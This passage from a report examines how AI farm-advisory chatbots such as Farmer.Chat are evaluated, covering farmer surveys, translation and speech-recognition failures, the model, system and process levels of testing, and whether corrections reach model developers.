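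The score also measures how much farmers like a service, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that this is a poor guide to whether advice is good. The farmers' reasons are more useful. Those who would not recommend a service mostly complained that its information was incomplete or not relevant to them. Half of those who had not followed the advice said they couldn't get or afford what it required.

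60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a separate survey of 450 Farmer.Chat users in Kenya, used a better method. Researchers took users' recent questions and the app's answers from Digital Green's records. They reminded each farmer of a question and asked what the farmer had done about it, without showing the app's answer. Later they compared the farmers' accounts with the app's recommendations.

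Only 49 per cent of the farmers' actions matched the advice fully or partly, yet 90 per cent of users reported no problems with the app, and its net promoter score was 63. Farmers may have misremembered the advice, misunderstood it, or sensibly adapted it to their land. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but an extension agent would have good reason to visit and ask about each mismatch.

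This sample was even less typical, since 51 per cent of the farmers had been to a university, polytechnic or similar institution and 28 per cent were women. One woman said that when she photographed a diseased avocado, the app responded that avocado was "not in the app". Farmer.Chat had covered avocados in Kenya since at least 2024, so the fault may have been in the picture search, but she had no way of knowing that.

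### Advice in one direction

*Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2025) examines Farmer.Chat using interviews, surveys and usage data. The researchers found that it gave farmers better access to advice and made the advice more personal, but that it "still leans towards individualised, one-way communication". They think it needs links to groups that farmers already trust, and ways for farmers' experience to change both individual answers and the assumptions behind the advice. Singh also worked on Digital Green's 2024 paper, so the criticism comes partly from an insider, which makes it more credible.

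Farmer.Chat has ratings, comments and complete logs, but these mostly help Digital Green answer the same questions better. The Rockefeller Foundation had hoped for more, suggesting early on that farmers could use the app to share their own innovations, which could then inform research and policy. But a farmer who has found a cheaper way to control a pest has no obvious reason to tell a chatbot about it.

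In *Grounding AI in practice*, Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju (2025) think that AI tools should talk with farmers the way good extension agents do. In March 2025, they held focus groups in Malawi with about 30 extension officers from seven countries. The officers described how they greet people, make small talk, ask questions, and adjust their advice as they learn about the farm. Many AI tools instead answer immediately, as an expert would. A chatbot that asked questions first would give better advice, and its logs would be much more useful to anyone investigating a failure.

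The essay also warns against copying extension's mistakes. Services have often given generic advice, excluded women, and tied advice to sales or even to voting. A model trained on old extension documents may learn the biases in them. Farmers have also rarely helped evaluate extension programmes, and AI services could easily leave them out too.

The essay's praise of extension for listening to farmers and learning from them needs qualifying. It may be true of a good agent's conversations, but under T&V little of what agents heard had much influence on research. The evidence also comes from officers describing their own work, and the focus groups included no farmers as such. Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju argue that AI can't fully replace agents partly because it has no emotions. For feedback, a more practical reason is that an app can't go into the field and check the underside of a leaf.

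### Testing the model, the system and the process

A team has to test more than the model to find these failures. The CGIAR guidance *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues, May 2026) recommends three separate levels of evaluation.

| Level | What to evaluate | A failure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Facts and reasoning | The model recommends the wrong dose |
| System | Whether farmers can use the service and find it relevant | Farmers tap a button's label, which does nothing |
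| Process | Oversight, risks and the role of human experts | Nobody reviews answers in one of the languages |

The button failure in the table is real, while the other two are invented examples. Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, found that users of one of its apps often tapped the words next to a button instead of the button itself, so they had trouble finding the settings for language, prices and temperature. Testing the model's knowledge would not have revealed this problem.

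The Exchange Platform's results support testing the levels separately. Agronomists rated several language models' answers to written English questions very highly, with no statistically significant differences between the models. But farmers were asking questions aloud in Hindi and Swahili, and some of their words changed before reaching the model. The written test did not cover this problem, so on its own it would have made the services look nearly finished.

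AI models that work well on their own can give poor results when combined. Digital Green and its partners recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers to train a Gikuyu speech recogniser. It became the best available at the time, but results were much worse once the team passed its text to a translation model. One likely cause is a small mark above some vowels, which different models write differently. A Gikuyu speaker can read either version, but the translation model produces very different English depending on which mark it receives.

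The guidance covers the process level least. It recommends measuring whether women and other groups benefit equally, which is sensible because averages can hide large gaps. But it doesn't suggest measuring how many reported errors are fixed or how long the fixes take, so a service could do well on every proposed measure and still ignore its users' complaints.

The International Food Policy Research Institute, part of CGIAR, is observing how farmers and extension agents use Farmer.Chat in the field, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. The project runs until 2027 and should provide more evidence about agents. Early observations suggest that farmers trust advice more when it agrees with their experience and with what other advisers have told them. This is often reasonable, but it also means that they may accept familiar mistakes and reject better advice that is new to them.

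### How far does a correction travel?

A correction helps different people depending on where somebody makes it.

| What somebody corrects | Who gets better answers |
|---|---|
| A document in the library | Users of that service |
| The instructions to the model, or a list of local crop names | Users of that service |
| The service's own fine-tuned copy of a model | Users of that service |
| A public dataset | Users of any model whose developer trains on it |
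| The underlying model | Everyone who uses it |

Nearly all the documented corrections belong in the first three rows. Digital Green updates its documents, matches thousands of local crop names to a standard vocabulary, and fine-tunes its own copies of OpenAI's models. The Exchange Platform's teams also fixed many errors by hand, for example by building dictionaries. These repairs are useful, and a local team can make them without anyone's permission.

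There seems to be no documented case of a developer changing an underlying model because farmers or extension agents found a fault in it. Digital Green's 2024 paper describes none. Digital Green's account of its partnership with OpenAI praises the models' quality and low cost but describes no route for reporting faults. The Exchange Platform's technical paper traces the paddy error to Google's and Bhashini's translation models but doesn't mention anyone telling either organisation. Staff may still have reported faults privately, especially since Digital Green and OpenAI work together.

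The paddy error would have been unusually easy to report, because a list of the spellings with their wrong and right translations would fit on one page. But a team that has added the spellings to its own dictionary has little reason to write to Google, and farmers who use another service built on the same translation model may still get answers about money when they ask about paddy.

Digital Green has made some of its corrections available to developers by publishing two datasets, one of answers that experts have verified and one of experts' choices between competing answers. OpenAI or any other developer could train or test a model on them. It is not documented whether any developer has done so, and developers can't learn from a dataset which fault is hurting farmers now.

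Collis and colleagues hope that shared tests of farming knowledge and less common languages will encourage developers to improve their models, but they warn that private companies may invest too little in these areas because they are not very profitable. Their own test has only 114 questions, and they keep it private so that developers can't train models on the answers. It also failed to distinguish good models from better ones. A test that included farmers' recordings and their own spellings would probably show developers more clearly what needs fixing.
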